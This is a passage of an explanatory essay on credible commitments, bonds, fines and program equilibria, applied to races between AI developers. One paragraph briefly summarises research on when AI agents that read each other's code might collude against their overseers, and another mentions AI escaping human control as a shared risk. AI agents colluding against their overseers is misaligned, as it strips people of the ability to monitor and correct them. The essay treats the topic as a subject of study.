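An unconditional commitment fixes what a player will do whatever the other does. When two drivers approach a narrow bridge, it helps the one who visibly can't stop, because the other then has to give way. In the prisoner's dilemma, it benefits the rival instead. If A binds itself to pace in round ten, B can get 3 points by pacing or 5 by racing, so it races. If A binds itself to pace in all ten rounds, B gets 50 points and A gets none. The same commitment would work in the coordination game described earlier, where a shared danger reduces B's payoff from racing alone to 2 points.

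Schelling used the word "threat" only for a conditional response that the threatener would prefer not to carry out when the time came. If A announces that it will race in round ten should B race, it is describing what it would do anyway, which Schelling called a warning. The announcement can't influence B, because B expects A to race even if B paces. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling wrote that every threat needs a matching assurance. "One more step and I shoot" stops people only if they believe that standing still will keep them safe. A can't give B such an assurance in the last round.

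A harsher threat could change B's behaviour without protecting B. Suppose A can bind itself to take 3 points from B whenever B races. Against a racing A, B would then get minus 2 by racing and 0 by pacing, so B would pace and A would get 5. Carrying out the threat might greatly reduce A's own payoff, but if B believed the threat, A would never have to carry it out.

Mutual pacing requires a promise. Schelling defined a promise as a commitment to the other party in a bargain, who can hold the promiser to it or release the promiser from it. He thought a promise was necessary whenever an agreement leaves any incentive to cheat. *Credible Commitments*, a text on threats and promises between states, explains that promises are hard to make believable because a promise leaves its maker worse off when it succeeds, whereas a threat does so when it fails. If A's promise to pace succeeds in round ten,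 B paces, and A must then keep its promise when it would most like to break it, giving up the 2 extra points it could get by racing.

A promise about the last round can also affect earlier rounds. Suppose A and B sign an enforceable contract to pace in round ten, provided that both have paced in the first nine rounds. A developer that races in round nine gains 2 points immediately but loses 2 in round ten, because the contract lapses and both race, so it breaks even. It would lose more than it gained by racing any earlier. In the standard example, a contract that a court enforces in only one round is therefore just enough to support pacing in all ten. A regulator that secures pacing in round ten regardless of earlier conduct does not support pacing in the earlier rounds.

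### What the other side must see and understand

A commitment influences a rival only if the rival knows about it, so the house buyer's bet achieves nothing if the seller never hears of it. The seller may also need proof. Schelling observed that a person can send a signed cheque by post but can't prove over the telephone that he has signed one. Timing also matters, because two bargainers who commit themselves by letter may be bound to incompatible demands if their letters cross.

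In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell showed that even a tiny error in what the rival sees can destroy the value of a commitment. In the game where B moves first, suppose A decides in private whether to sign the binding promise, and B receives a report of that decision that is wrong 5% of the time. If B were certain that A signs, it would treat a report that A hadn't signed as a mistake and pace anyway. A would then do better not to sign, because it could race and get 5 points instead of 3. B therefore can't be certain that A signs, and if neither developer randomises, the only equilibrium outcome is that both race.

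Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that Bagwell's result depends on excluding random choices. If players can randomise, there is also an equilibrium close to the one they would reach if they could observe commitments perfectly. In this example, A signs about 90% of the time. B always paces after a report that A has signed, and paces 46% of the time after a report that it hasn't. On average A gets about 2.9 points and B about 2.7. If only 1% of reports are wrong, A signs 98% of the time. Van Damme and Hurkens also gave reasons to expect players to settle on this kind of equilibrium, although mutual racing remains possible. Inspections of AI developers could therefore be useful even if they are imperfect, but only if a bad report sometimes has consequences, because a developer can safely cheat if everybody explains bad reports away.

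The rival must also believe that the commitment would be hard to undo. Schelling noted a weakness in the buyer's bet: the seller could find the third person and pay them a modest sum to release the buyer. Betting with many people would make that more expensive. Nothing makes a pledge hard to undo. Vague terms cause a subtler problem, because they let a party reinterpret what it committed to. The US commitment to Berlin clearly covered the western sector, where its troops were stationed, but was weaker for the city as a whole. When the Berlin Wall went up, the US could interpret its obligations as not requiring force, and Schelling thought the Soviets had probably anticipated this. A limit on the size of a training run would invite similar arguments about whether two linked runs count as one.

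Even a serious and visible commitment may fail to convince the other side. In 1950 China tried to warn the US that it would fight if American forces occupied all of North Korea, but the Americans kept advancing. Schelling could not tell whether they had missed the warning, misunderstood it or disbelieved it. He also advised bargainers to attach their promises to things that both sides can observe, even if these are not quite what they care about. A rival can check a limit on computing power, but not a promise to develop AI responsibly.

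### Which means of commitment survive a known last round

Reputation is often the only means of commitment available. A union that negotiates with many employers can refuse a concession to one because the others would hear of it. Schelling added that people can also stake their reputation with the party they are dealing with, if the two will meet again. Developers A and B will not meet again after a known last round, so A's reputation with B then has no further value to A. A's reputation with customers, employees or governments may still matter, but only if they care whether A kept its word to B and still have some influence over A.

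Dividing an agreement into small steps also works only if there are more steps to come. In Schelling's example, two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Neither wants to pay first, so they divide the gifts into many small contributions, and each risks only one contribution at a time. But there is still a last contribution. Suppose A and B divide round ten into ten steps, each with a tenth of the stakes. A developer that races in the last step gains only 0.2 points, which it might ignore if it accepts a payoff close to the best, as Radner's players do. If it takes every gain it can, cooperation unravels from the tenth step as it did from the tenth round. The developers also could not divide up a sudden breakthrough that gave one of them a decisive lead.

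A player with little future business to protect can delegate enforcement to an agent that has more. Schelling pointed out that a motorist may not bother to sue over one accident, but an insurance company has to carry out its threats to sue in order to protect its reputation in later cases. Developers could give a trustee control over their largest data centres. If the trustee's business depended on never releasing a client early, it would have a reason to enforce the limit in round ten even though the developers had no reason to respect it. This works only if a developer can't dismiss the trustee or take the data centres back.

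A contract can still bind developers in the last round because a court can enforce it after the game ends. Textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation, and Schelling explained that this right is useful because a company that nobody can sue can't make a convincing promise. The contract between A and B is also safer than the house buyer's bet, because only the party that a breach would hurt can release the other. If B expects to pace in round ten, it has no reason to let A race. But a contract fails if the law will not enforce it, if the company in breach cannot pay, or if winning the race puts a developer beyond the court's reach.

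Rival governments have no court above them to enforce their agreements. According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), Schelling and Morton Halperin set out the classic Cold War case for arms control in 1961, analysing how nuclear adversaries could use both legally binding agreements and less formal cooperative measures to reduce the risk of war, the damage it would do and the cost of preparing for it. An informal measure can be useful while both sides want to continue it, but neither side wants to cooperate in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma.

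Hostages can secure an agreement even when the parties have no court to enforce it and no future relationship to protect. Rulers once sent their children to live with a rival, who could harm them if the agreement failed. Schelling suggested, as a thought experiment, that every American five-year-old could attend kindergarten in Russia, which would make an American nuclear attack on Russia almost unthinkable. The modern equivalent for a company is a bond, which is money or another asset that the company puts up in advance and loses if it breaks the agreement. A developer that races in the last round still loses its bond, as long as the holder is someone it can't overpower. The bond must be worth more to the developer than what it would gain by racing.

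The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to commerce in 1983. A supplier may hesitate to build a specialised plant for one buyer, because the plant would be worth little if the buyer cancelled. The buyer can reassure the supplier by putting up something it would lose by cancelling. If the loss matches the supplier's investment, the buyer will cancel only when the order is no longer worthwhile for the two of them together. Williamson thought swaps of petroleum products between rival oil companies in Canada worked partly this way, since each company made itself vulnerable to the other.

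Schelling and Williamson both saw problems with hostages. Schelling noted that a king who sends his daughter to his enemy's court may be unable to prove that he loves her. Williamson worried that the holder might invent a breach in order to keep the hostage. He recommended offering something that the owner values and the holder doesn't, so a king who loved two daughters equally should send the less beautiful one. The risk of an invented breach is a reason for AI developers not to let a rival collect the bond, or at least to let a neutral party decide whether a breach has occurred.

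### A state that might no longer need to keep its word

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine a promise that would have to hold in an especially difficult last round. They suppose that AI might give the US a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way by every means of power indefinitely. They doubt that this is possible, but other states might fear it enough to start a war to prevent it. The US could try to reassure them by committing not to threaten their survival. This would restrict how the US used AI without requiring it to develop AI more slowly.

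They divide the available measures into costly signals and foreclosure guarantees. Costly signals come in four kinds:

| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise that audiences would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base |
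| Reducible cost | Now, with money back if it keeps its word | Assets placed in escrow |

Sunk and instalment costs work badly here because they leave the later choice unchanged. An aggressive state would gladly accept them to avoid attack until it was too strong to stop. Tying hands could change the choice, but voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, and other states may no longer be able to. Patell and Guest find assets in escrow more promising, since the loss doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval. But the gains from dominating the world might exceed any sum a state could deposit. Patell and Guest add that a state's intentions may change when its leaders change or when it gains power, so even assurances that are sincere today may not be reliable.

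A foreclosure guarantee would remove the option of threatening other states. For example, the US could build AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities, or that refuse to use them no matter who gives the order. Patell and Guest treat this as a particularly strong form of tying hands. Such a guarantee would avoid the question of whether any penalty is large enough, but nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would have to verify that the known systems are safe and that no secret ones exist. A harmless system might also help invent weapons or build a successor without the restriction.

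The commitment need not be perfect, however. If rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the US would abuse it, modest reassurance might be enough to prevent a war. Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several measures that would each be inadequate alone.

### When the limit proves wrong

Developers that bind themselves to a limit must choose it before they know what later AI systems will be like. The limit may prove too strict and stop useful work without improving safety, or too loose because better methods produce dangerous systems with less computing power. Suppose mutual pacing is worth 3 points to each developer if the limit is sensible but 0 if it is mistaken, while mutual racing is worth 1 in either case. An unbreakable agreement is then worth signing only if the chance of a mistake is below two thirds.

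The features that make a commitment believable also make it difficult to correct, as the US found with Quemoy, an island near the Chinese coast that the Chinese Nationalists held. Schelling thought that by 1958 the US might have preferred to have no commitment there. But abandoning the island under pressure would have cast doubt on other US commitments, and the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek made retreat even harder by moving many of his best troops there.

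An escape clause could help, but if A alone can decide that the limit is mistaken, A has an excuse to race. A promise in Schelling's sense offers a better way out, because each side can release the other. If both developers conclude that the limit is mistaken, they can drop it and get 1 point each instead of 0. If they disagree, they need someone else to judge. Under some foreclosure guarantees, nobody could release anyone. Patell and Guest consider AI systems that would build successors only if those successors kept the same restrictions, and warn that the same technique could lock in badly chosen or malicious principles.

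## How large a penalty must be, and why its terms matter

In the ten-round example, the size of the fine or bond needed to deter a breach depends heavily on what the agreement allows the other developer to do after the first breach.

### A fine for each breach

Suppose a regulator fines a developer F points for every round in which it races, but can prove a breach only with probability q, so the expected fine is qF. The rival always learns by the end of the round what the developer did. If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 5 − qF by racing, so pacing is better for A if qF is above 2. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 − qF by racing, so pacing is better if qF is above 1.

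An expected fine above 2 satisfies both conditions. Both developers then pace in round ten whatever has happened before, so by backward induction they also pace in every earlier round.

If the regulator can prove every breach, a fine just above 2 points is enough. If it can prove half of them, the fine must exceed 4, and if it can prove one in ten, 20, which is two thirds of what a developer earns by pacing for the whole game. Better inspection can replace a larger fine and sometimes must do so, because AI laws usually cap fines and a company can't pay more than it owns. If a developer can lose at most 10 points, the regulator has to prove more than one breach in five.

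### A fine that is too small

An expected fine below 1 leaves racing the better choice whatever the rival does. Between 1 and 2, the game changes in a less obvious way. With an expected fine of 1.5, the payoffs in one round are these:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 3.5 |
| **A races** | A gets 3.5, B gets 0 | A gets −0.5, B gets −0.5 |

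A now wants to race if B paces and to pace if B races, which makes this a game of chicken. It has two equilibria in which one developer races and the other paces, and a third in which each paces with probability one half and gets 1.5 points on average.

Because these equilibria give different payoffs, the game meets Benoit and Krishna's condition for cooperation before a known last round. Suppose A and B plan to pace for nine rounds and then each toss a coin to choose between pacing and racing in round ten. If one of them races alone before round ten, it must pace in the remaining rounds while the other races. The punished developer will accept this, because racing as well would give it −0.5 points a round instead of 0. A developer that races in round nine gains 0.5 points but loses the 1.5 it expected from round ten, and one that races earlier loses more. If both keep to the plan, each can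 expect 9 × 3 + 1.5 = 28.5 points, compared with 10 if there were no fine.

But the same fine allows an equilibrium in which A races in all ten rounds and B always paces. A gets 35 points after paying its expected fines, and B gets none. B can't improve on this by racing too, because the expected fine would leave it worse off than pacing does.

### One bond for the whole agreement

Suppose instead that each developer deposits a bond with a neutral holder before round one and loses the whole bond the first time it breaks the agreement. There is no other penalty, and the holder can prove every breach. The agreement must also specify what happens to B's bond if A races first.

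One option is to release B from the agreement once A breaks it. A loses its bond, the holder returns B's, and both developers race in the remaining rounds. If A breaks the agreement in round ten, it gains 2 points and loses the bond. If A breaks it earlier, it also loses 2 points in each remaining round, as under the round-ten contract described above, so B's retaliation is enough to deter this. The bond only has to deter a breach in round ten, and any bond worth more than 2 points does so. Pacing throughout is then the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided that both developers lose their bonds if they first race in the same round. If the holder returns both bonds in that case, mutual racing becomes an equilibrium again.

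The other option is for the bond to bind each developer whatever the other does. Suppose the bond is 2.5 and A starts racing in round eight. B could race in rounds nine and ten, but it would earn 2 points and lose 2.5, so it keeps pacing and gets nothing. A gets 15 − 2.5 = 12.5 points from the last three rounds instead of 9. The table shows A's most profitable breach, or its least costly one, when B plans to pace until A races:

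| Size of bond | If A's breach releases B | If B stays bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | A loses 0.5 by racing in round ten | A gains 3.5 by racing from round eight |
| 6.5 | A loses 4.5 by racing in round ten | A gains 7.5 by racing from round four |
| 12 | A loses 10 by racing in round ten | A gains 8 by racing from round one |
| 21 | A loses 19 by racing in round ten | A loses 1 by racing from round one |

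Without any bond, A could gain only 2 points by racing in round ten. The smaller bonds in the last column make cheating more profitable than that because they stop B from retaliating. A rule that forbids racing under any circumstances protects whichever developer cheats first, though it may look stricter than one with a release clause. To deter A from racing in all ten rounds, a bond without a release clause must exceed 50 − 30 = 20 points, or 2 per round. In a game of a hundred rounds it would have to exceed 200, while a bond with a release clause could stay just above 2.

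A release clause also requires proof. If the holder can prove only half of all breaches, the bond must exceed 4 to deter racing in round ten, and B stays bound after any breach that the holder can't prove. A lower standard of proof would free B sooner but also make it easier for B to race on a false accusation.

### Commitments that respond to other commitments

A release clause makes each developer's duty depend on what the other has done. A commitment can also depend on what the other side has committed to, before either side has moved. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which two players submit computer programs instead of moves. Each program reads the other's code and then chooses a move, possibly at random. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

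In the simplest case, each developer submits a program that paces if the other program is an exact copy of it and races otherwise. Two copies pace, and each developer gets 3 points. A developer that submits anything else faces a racing rival and gets at most 1. This works even in a single round, so a known last round causes no difficulty. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) traces the idea back to the 1980s and notes that it fails unless both sides submit exactly the same program. The paper also describes a more tolerant program, which paces with a probability of 1% and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. The 1% chance eventually ends the chain of simulations within simulations. Two such programs always pace, while a program that always races gets only 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 points against one.

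Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, extend the idea from programs to any device that acts for a player, such as an agent or a contract. In one example, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma and can each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse for a spouse than any other choice, and if both spouses hire one, they cooperate.

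Their devices respond to the rival's device rather than to the move it produces, because promises that respond to moves can leave the outcome undetermined or contradict each other. Suppose AI developers A and B each announce that they will do whatever the other does. Both announcements are true if both pace and also if both race, so they don't determine what either developer will do. If A promised to match B and B promised to do the opposite of A, no pair of moves would fit both promises. A well-formed commitment has to specify a definite move for every commitment the rival might make.

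Kalai and colleagues prove that such devices let the players of any finite two-person game reach, in equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could guarantee itself against a hostile rival. That minimum is 1 point in one round of the standard example. Taking part is voluntary, because a player can also choose a move without a device, and the rival's device then has no access to that move. The theorem also covers outcomes that depend on chance. Each player submits a secret number between 0 and 1, and the devices add the two numbers and use the digits after the decimal point as a lottery draw. If one player picks its number at random, the other can't influence the result.

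This freedom makes it harder to settle on an outcome. One equilibrium gives both developers 3 points. In another, a fair lottery decides whether both pace or A races alone, which gives A an average of 4 points and B 1.5. Developers would have to agree on which contract to sign, and Kalai and colleagues expect ordinary talk to help. They also say that their devices are mathematical constructs and may not correspond to anything natural in real life.

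### What happens when commitments are only partly visible

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved new results about programs that read each other's code, and checked the proofs with the proof-checking software Lean. They want to know when AI agents might collude against the people overseeing them, so the cooperation in their models is usually unwelcome. But the mathematics is the same when cooperation is welcome, and they include company bylaws and government constitutions among the "programs" the theory could describe.

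One of their results compares two programs that differ in where they place the burden of proof. A suspicious program races unless it can find a proof, within a fixed length, that the other program will pace. A trusting program paces unless it can prove that the other will race. Andrew Critch and colleagues had already shown that two copies of the suspicious program pace with each other if the length limit is large enough, but which of the two programs would do better had been an open problem.

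Duclaux and colleagues used a symmetry argument to work out what happens when the suspicious program plays the trusting one. Swapping "pace" and "race" everywhere in the suspicious program produces the trusting one. The same swap turns any valid proof about the programs into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. The suspicious program paces only when it has proved that its opponent will pace too, so it can't be the one that paces alone. It therefore races, and the trusting program paces and gets the worst payoff. An agreement that presumes compliance until someone proves a breach is open to the same kind of exploitation.

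They also prove that commitments may not change the outcome when they are only partly visible. If each player can always switch to a program that makes a different move but looks the same to the rival, then equilibria in which players don't choose their programs at random have exactly the same outcomes as in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that both race. Seeing part of a rival's commitment is useless if the rival can change its behaviour without changing that part. For example, a developer could let inspectors into one data centre and race in another.

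Cooperation can appear abruptly as visibility increases. Duclaux and colleagues studied a collection of eight programs and measured visibility as how much of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity a signal removes, on a scale from 0 to 1. At first, a program paced only if it assigned a probability of at least 80% to facing an opponent it would pace with if it could identify it. With one type of signal, every equilibrium at a visibility of 0.47 was mutual racing, and at 0.48 an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared. With a 50% threshold, programs could cooperate at 0.14, and with a 100% threshold they needed full visibility. These numbers depend on the eight programs chosen, and the outcomes of two pairings depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs.

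### Giving up options separately

Signing a contract that refers to the other side's contract requires close coordination. A simpler possibility is for each player to publicly restrict the set of plans it may follow before the repeated game begins. García-Jurado, Méndez-Naya and Patrone studied this in *Unilateral Commitments in Finitely Repeated Games* (2000). Julio González-Díaz's *Essays on Competition and Cooperation in Game Theoretical Models* summarises his later work with García-Jurado, which shows that such commitments always allow weaker assumptions in the folk theorems, the results about which payoffs repeated play can sustain. Renou's *Commitment games* (2009) finds that they can make full cooperation possible in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, although that game doesn't meet Benoit and Krishna's condition.

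In the ten-round example, suppose A and B each bind themselves to two rules. Each will always race once the other has raced, and neither will be the first to race except possibly in round nine. If nobody has raced before round ten, both must then pace. A developer that races in round nine while the other paces gets 5 points in that round and 1 in round ten. If it paces instead, it gets 3 in each. Both totals are 6, so neither developer gains by racing, and both can pace for all ten rounds.

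A's right to race in round nine gives B a reason to accept the rules. If B kept all its options, A would expect B to race in round ten, so A would race in round nine. B would expect this and race in round eight. B would then end up with 7 × 3 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 28 points, fewer than the 30 it gets by accepting the rules. If A had also given up the right to race in round nine, B could have kept its options, raced in round ten and got 32.

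These rules are conditional, because each specifies what A may do after B has raced or paced. Unconditional limits on speed are less effective. *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) models two players who each choose an action on a continuous scale, which could represent the speed of development. Each player first rules out part of the scale. Both see what remains, and each then chooses once from its own remaining range. Bade and colleagues prove that in any outcome the players can reach this way, at least one of them is making its best reply in the original, unrestricted game.

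Suppose full speed is each developer's best choice whatever the other does. Then at least one developer must be going at full speed. The other gains nothing by holding back, since its restraint wouldn't slow its rival, so both race. Limits of this kind can help when a developer's best speed depends on its rival's. Bade and colleagues give the example of two countries that compete for capital by cutting taxes, and suggest that restrictions could moderate the race to the bottom. But they also show that the outcomes are almost never efficient, meaning another outcome would be better for both.

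Tightening the limits gradually over many rounds also makes no difference in their model, because only the final choice affects payoffs. Earlier work by Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas found that gradual steps help when players earn something at every step and can never reduce their cooperation. The order of the steps can matter too. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe research on disarmament in which players take turns to give up options, and each verifies the other's last step before taking its own. Players can always reach cooperation this way if they can also rule out particular random mixtures of moves. If they can't, cooperation may be impossible, and determining whether it is possible can be computationally very hard.

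### Offers of payment

Rivals could also pay each other to pace. Suppose that before a single round, each developer makes a binding offer to pay the other 2.5 points for pacing. If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing, because the payments cancel out, and 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 by racing. If B races, A gets 2.5 by pacing and 1 by racing. Pacing is better whatever the rival does, so two voluntary offers seem to solve the dilemma without a regulator.

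The difficulty is that A can do better by making a different offer. Suppose B's offer stands, but A now offers to pay B 2 points whenever A itself paces, and 1.1 points if B paces while A races. The payoffs become:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3.5, B gets 2.5 | A gets 0.5, B gets 4.5 |
| **A races** | A gets 3.9, B gets 1.1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A will now race whatever B does. B's best reply is to pace, which gives it 1.1 rather than 1. By promising to hand back most of B's payment, A has removed its own reason to pace and raised its payoff from 3 to 3.9. The two generous offers are therefore not an equilibrium.

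Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie analysed such offers in 2005. *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012) credits them as apparently the first to study arbitrary payments of this kind, in which players announce their offers and then play the altered game. They found that players who make binding offers freely and simultaneously may fail to reach an efficient outcome. According to *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025), offers can even leave a game that already has an efficient equilibrium with inefficient ones, because each player uses its offers to reshape the game in its own favour. Geffner and colleagues show that players can restore efficiency with small, capped offers made in stages. A contract that takes effect only if both developers sign it also avoids the problem in the table, because B would not sign A's version.

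### Second thoughts after a breach

Contracts and threats can also fail because the parties renegotiate. Suppose A races in round three and the agreed response is mutual racing for the remaining seven rounds. Each developer would score 14 points fewer than if both returned to pacing, so B has good reason to forgive A. If A expects forgiveness, the threat no longer deters it.

A forfeited bond is more robust. With a bond of 2.5, A loses 0.5 points by racing once, even if B forgives it immediately and they sign a new agreement. But the holder must keep the money, because if B could return A's bond as part of the new deal, A might insist on this before agreeing to pace again.

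The agreement can also make the punishment attractive to the victim. Suppose that if A breaches, it must pace for one round while B races, and the holder keeps A's bond if A refuses. B gets 5 points in that round instead of 3, so it has no reason to waive the penalty. A gets 0 instead of 3, losing more than the 2 points it gained by cheating. Only the bond can deter a breach in round ten, because there is no later round in which A could be made to pace.

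Developers may also want to renegotiate before any breach. In the standard example, A can't profitably buy B's permission to race, because their combined score is 5 points if A races alone and 6 if both pace. If racing alone were worth 8 points, A could pay B 3.5 for its permission and keep 4.5, and both would do better than if they both paced. An agreement between developers could therefore collapse by mutual consent just when one of them was close to a very valuable breakthrough. If the limit is also meant to protect other people, their representative needs a veto over lifting it.

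### Private information

The calculations so far assume that everyone knows the payoffs. An expected fine of 3 deters a developer whose temptation is 2, but not one that privately believes its next model will be decisive and so values racing alone at 10 points instead of 5. The regulator would need an expected fine above 7 to deter that developer, and the developer has a strong incentive to hide its belief.

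Inspection could reveal some of this information, but developers may have good reasons to refuse it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which two countries are about to fight over territory. The second country could avoid war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack, so it refuses, and war may follow. An AI developer that let a rival verify its computing power might similarly expose trade secrets or security flaws.

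DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional as well. Each side's device reveals its information only to a rival whose device is committed to disclosing in return and to acting as agreed. They prove that such devices can sustain any efficient outcome in equilibrium, as long as it leaves each side at least as well off as it would be under the worst punishment its rivals could impose. They also construct programs that come close to this without having to be exact copies of each other. If these programs cooperate unconditionally with 1% probability at each step, a side that cheats can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

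They acknowledge that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems are transparent enough for this. A player would have to prove that the code it shows controls its behaviour, and the code might reveal the private information. One of their suggestions is for AI agents to place copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies inspect each other and report only what the devices permit. Independently trained systems might still be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated in advance.

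### Who makes the commitment binding

All these results assume that commitments are enforced. Bade and colleagues, for instance, assume that breaking a commitment is impossible or too damaging to consider. Kalai and colleagues ask whether players could create the commitment devices themselves or would need an outside body to do it, and leave the question open.

Penalties that players choose for themselves still need someone to collect them, because a player that can decline to pay has made only a pledge. In *Unilateral Commitments* (Briata, 2010), each player announces a limit and declares that it will pay a penalty for leaving it, which grows with the square of the distance. Briata regards such self-declared sanctions as a product of free will, comparable to corporate social responsibility. A squared penalty is weak against small breaches. If a developer gains 2 points for each unit by which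 it exceeds the limit, and the penalty is 10 times the square of the excess, it does best to exceed the limit by a tenth of a unit, which brings a gain of 0.2 points and a penalty of 0.1. A larger multiplier shrinks the excess but never eliminates it, so a fixed penalty for any breach is a better deterrent.

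## Models in which rival developers slow down without enforcement

Developers that fear the same disaster may slow down even if nobody can punish them for racing. An AI system that escaped human control could ruin the company that built it along with everyone else, so each company has a selfish reason to be cautious. Much depends on whether a company that slows down can expect its rivals to notice and do the same.

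In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early and influential model of an AI race, each team chooses only once how carefully to work, so no team can slow down in response to another's restraint. Less care makes a team more likely to finish first, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. If skill matters as much as cutting corners and each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, two teams take enough risk to cause a disaster half the time, and five teams 80% of the time. With two teams, the risk rises to two thirds if they know each other's abilities.

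### Stopping for good

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from these remarks and ask why coordination is hard. In their model, two firms improve their technology at a constant speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot resume. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Pushing the more advanced technology further risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Using existing technology is safe, so the danger ends once both firms stop.

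Suppose each month of development by firm A or firm B raises that firm's profit by 4% and lowers its rival's by 2%. The risk of disaster starts at 1% a month and doubles every six months. If B has stopped, A gains by continuing as long as the 4% outweighs the risk of losing everything. The risk reaches 4% a month after twelve months, so A stops then.

Now suppose that both firms are still developing at month twelve and each can see immediately when the other stops. If A stops, B is the only one left, so B stops too. If A continues, its best outcome is that B gets no further, because B's progress would reduce A's profit and could prolong the danger. Even then, the extra profit would not be worth the risk. A therefore does better to stop, and so does B. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium, neither firm goes past month twelve. The same argument works for more than two firms.

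Backward induction led to racing in every round of the ten-round game, but here it leads to restraint because the last firm still developing wants to stop. Its rival can foresee this, so it can safely stop as well.

The firms don't stop before month twelve, because if one stopped, the other would carry on until then. But month twelve is later than both would like. When they both continue for a month, each gains 4% from its own progress and loses 2% to its rival's, so the month is worth only 2% to each. With an enforceable agreement, they would both stop after six months, when the risk reaches 2% a month. The total chance of a disaster would then be about 8%, compared with 23% if they stop at month twelve. Even in this favourable model, enforcement would prevent most of the remaining danger, and the firms would want it for the sake of their own profits.

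The model also assumes that no firm can resume after stopping, which gives every firm a perfect way to commit itself. A real developer that halts a training run can restart it the following week, so its halt is closer to a pledge than to a binding commitment. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that their limit fails if firms can resume. Threats to resume could then sustain a race past month twelve or support an earlier stop.

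Another assumption is that the danger ends when development stops. If existing systems remain dangerous, a firm bears much of the risk whether it stops or not, and only the additional risk from going further gives it a reason to stop. A severe danger would therefore not restrain firms if further development no longer increased it. Greater danger from existing systems could even prolong the race, because firms that may not survive anyway have less to lose.

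### When news travels slowly or trust is low

If firms learn of each other's decisions only after a delay, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival continues, and it remains exposed to the danger its rival creates. If the delay is long enough, one equilibrium is for both firms to race forever, which makes an eventual disaster certain. There are still equilibria in which both firms stop, but nothing ensures that the firms will reach one.

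Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which both firms are already past the point where they should stop. If we measure time in years, a continuing race leads to disaster after one year on average, and the firms discount future profits at 10% a year. Stopping together immediately is worth more than eight times as much to each firm as racing forever. A firm therefore gains by stopping alone unless its rival would take more than 15 years on average to notice. Survival is so valuable that stopping alone is worthwhile even when the rival has only about a 6% chance of noticing before the disaster.

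The longest tolerable delay is very sensitive to the assumed numbers. It falls from 15 years to about 2.3 years if disaster takes 20 months on average and the firms discount future profits at 30% a year.

When detection is faster than this limit, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example. But each would prefer to stop second, because it can earn extra profit once its rival has stopped, so both may wait for a while. If detection is fast, the wait can't be long, because the extra profit from stopping second is small and the danger to both firms is large.

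Distrust is harder to overcome. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be irrational and never stop racing. This suspicion undermines cooperation, whereas Kreps and colleagues showed that even a small suspicion that a rival will reciprocate can sustain it. In the example with a one-year average wait for disaster, the firms race forever in every equilibrium if each puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 5%, even if they can observe each other perfectly. With the 20-month wait and heavier discounting, the threshold is 27%.

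Above this minimum, the effect of faster detection depends on how the firms try to stop. They can agree to stop on the same date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Suppose that disaster again takes one year on average and that each firm thinks there is a one-in-twelve chance that its rival is rational. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, the firms can stop together on an agreed date. With faster news, this agreement fails, because a firm would rather race past the date and stop only once it has proof that its rival has stopped. If the average delay is below about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will follow soon enough. Between these two thresholds, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

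Partial transparency could therefore make things worse for developers that barely trust each other. The seven-month figure comes from invented payoffs, so it is not a forecast. But it seems realistic that a developer that can easily check whether its rival has stopped has a reason to let the rival stop first.

Even fast detection and more trust don't guarantee cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh prove only an upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever. The limit is 25% if the odds that a rival is rational are twice the level at which stopping first becomes worthwhile, and 1% if they are ten times that level.

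### Slowing down while safety research catches up

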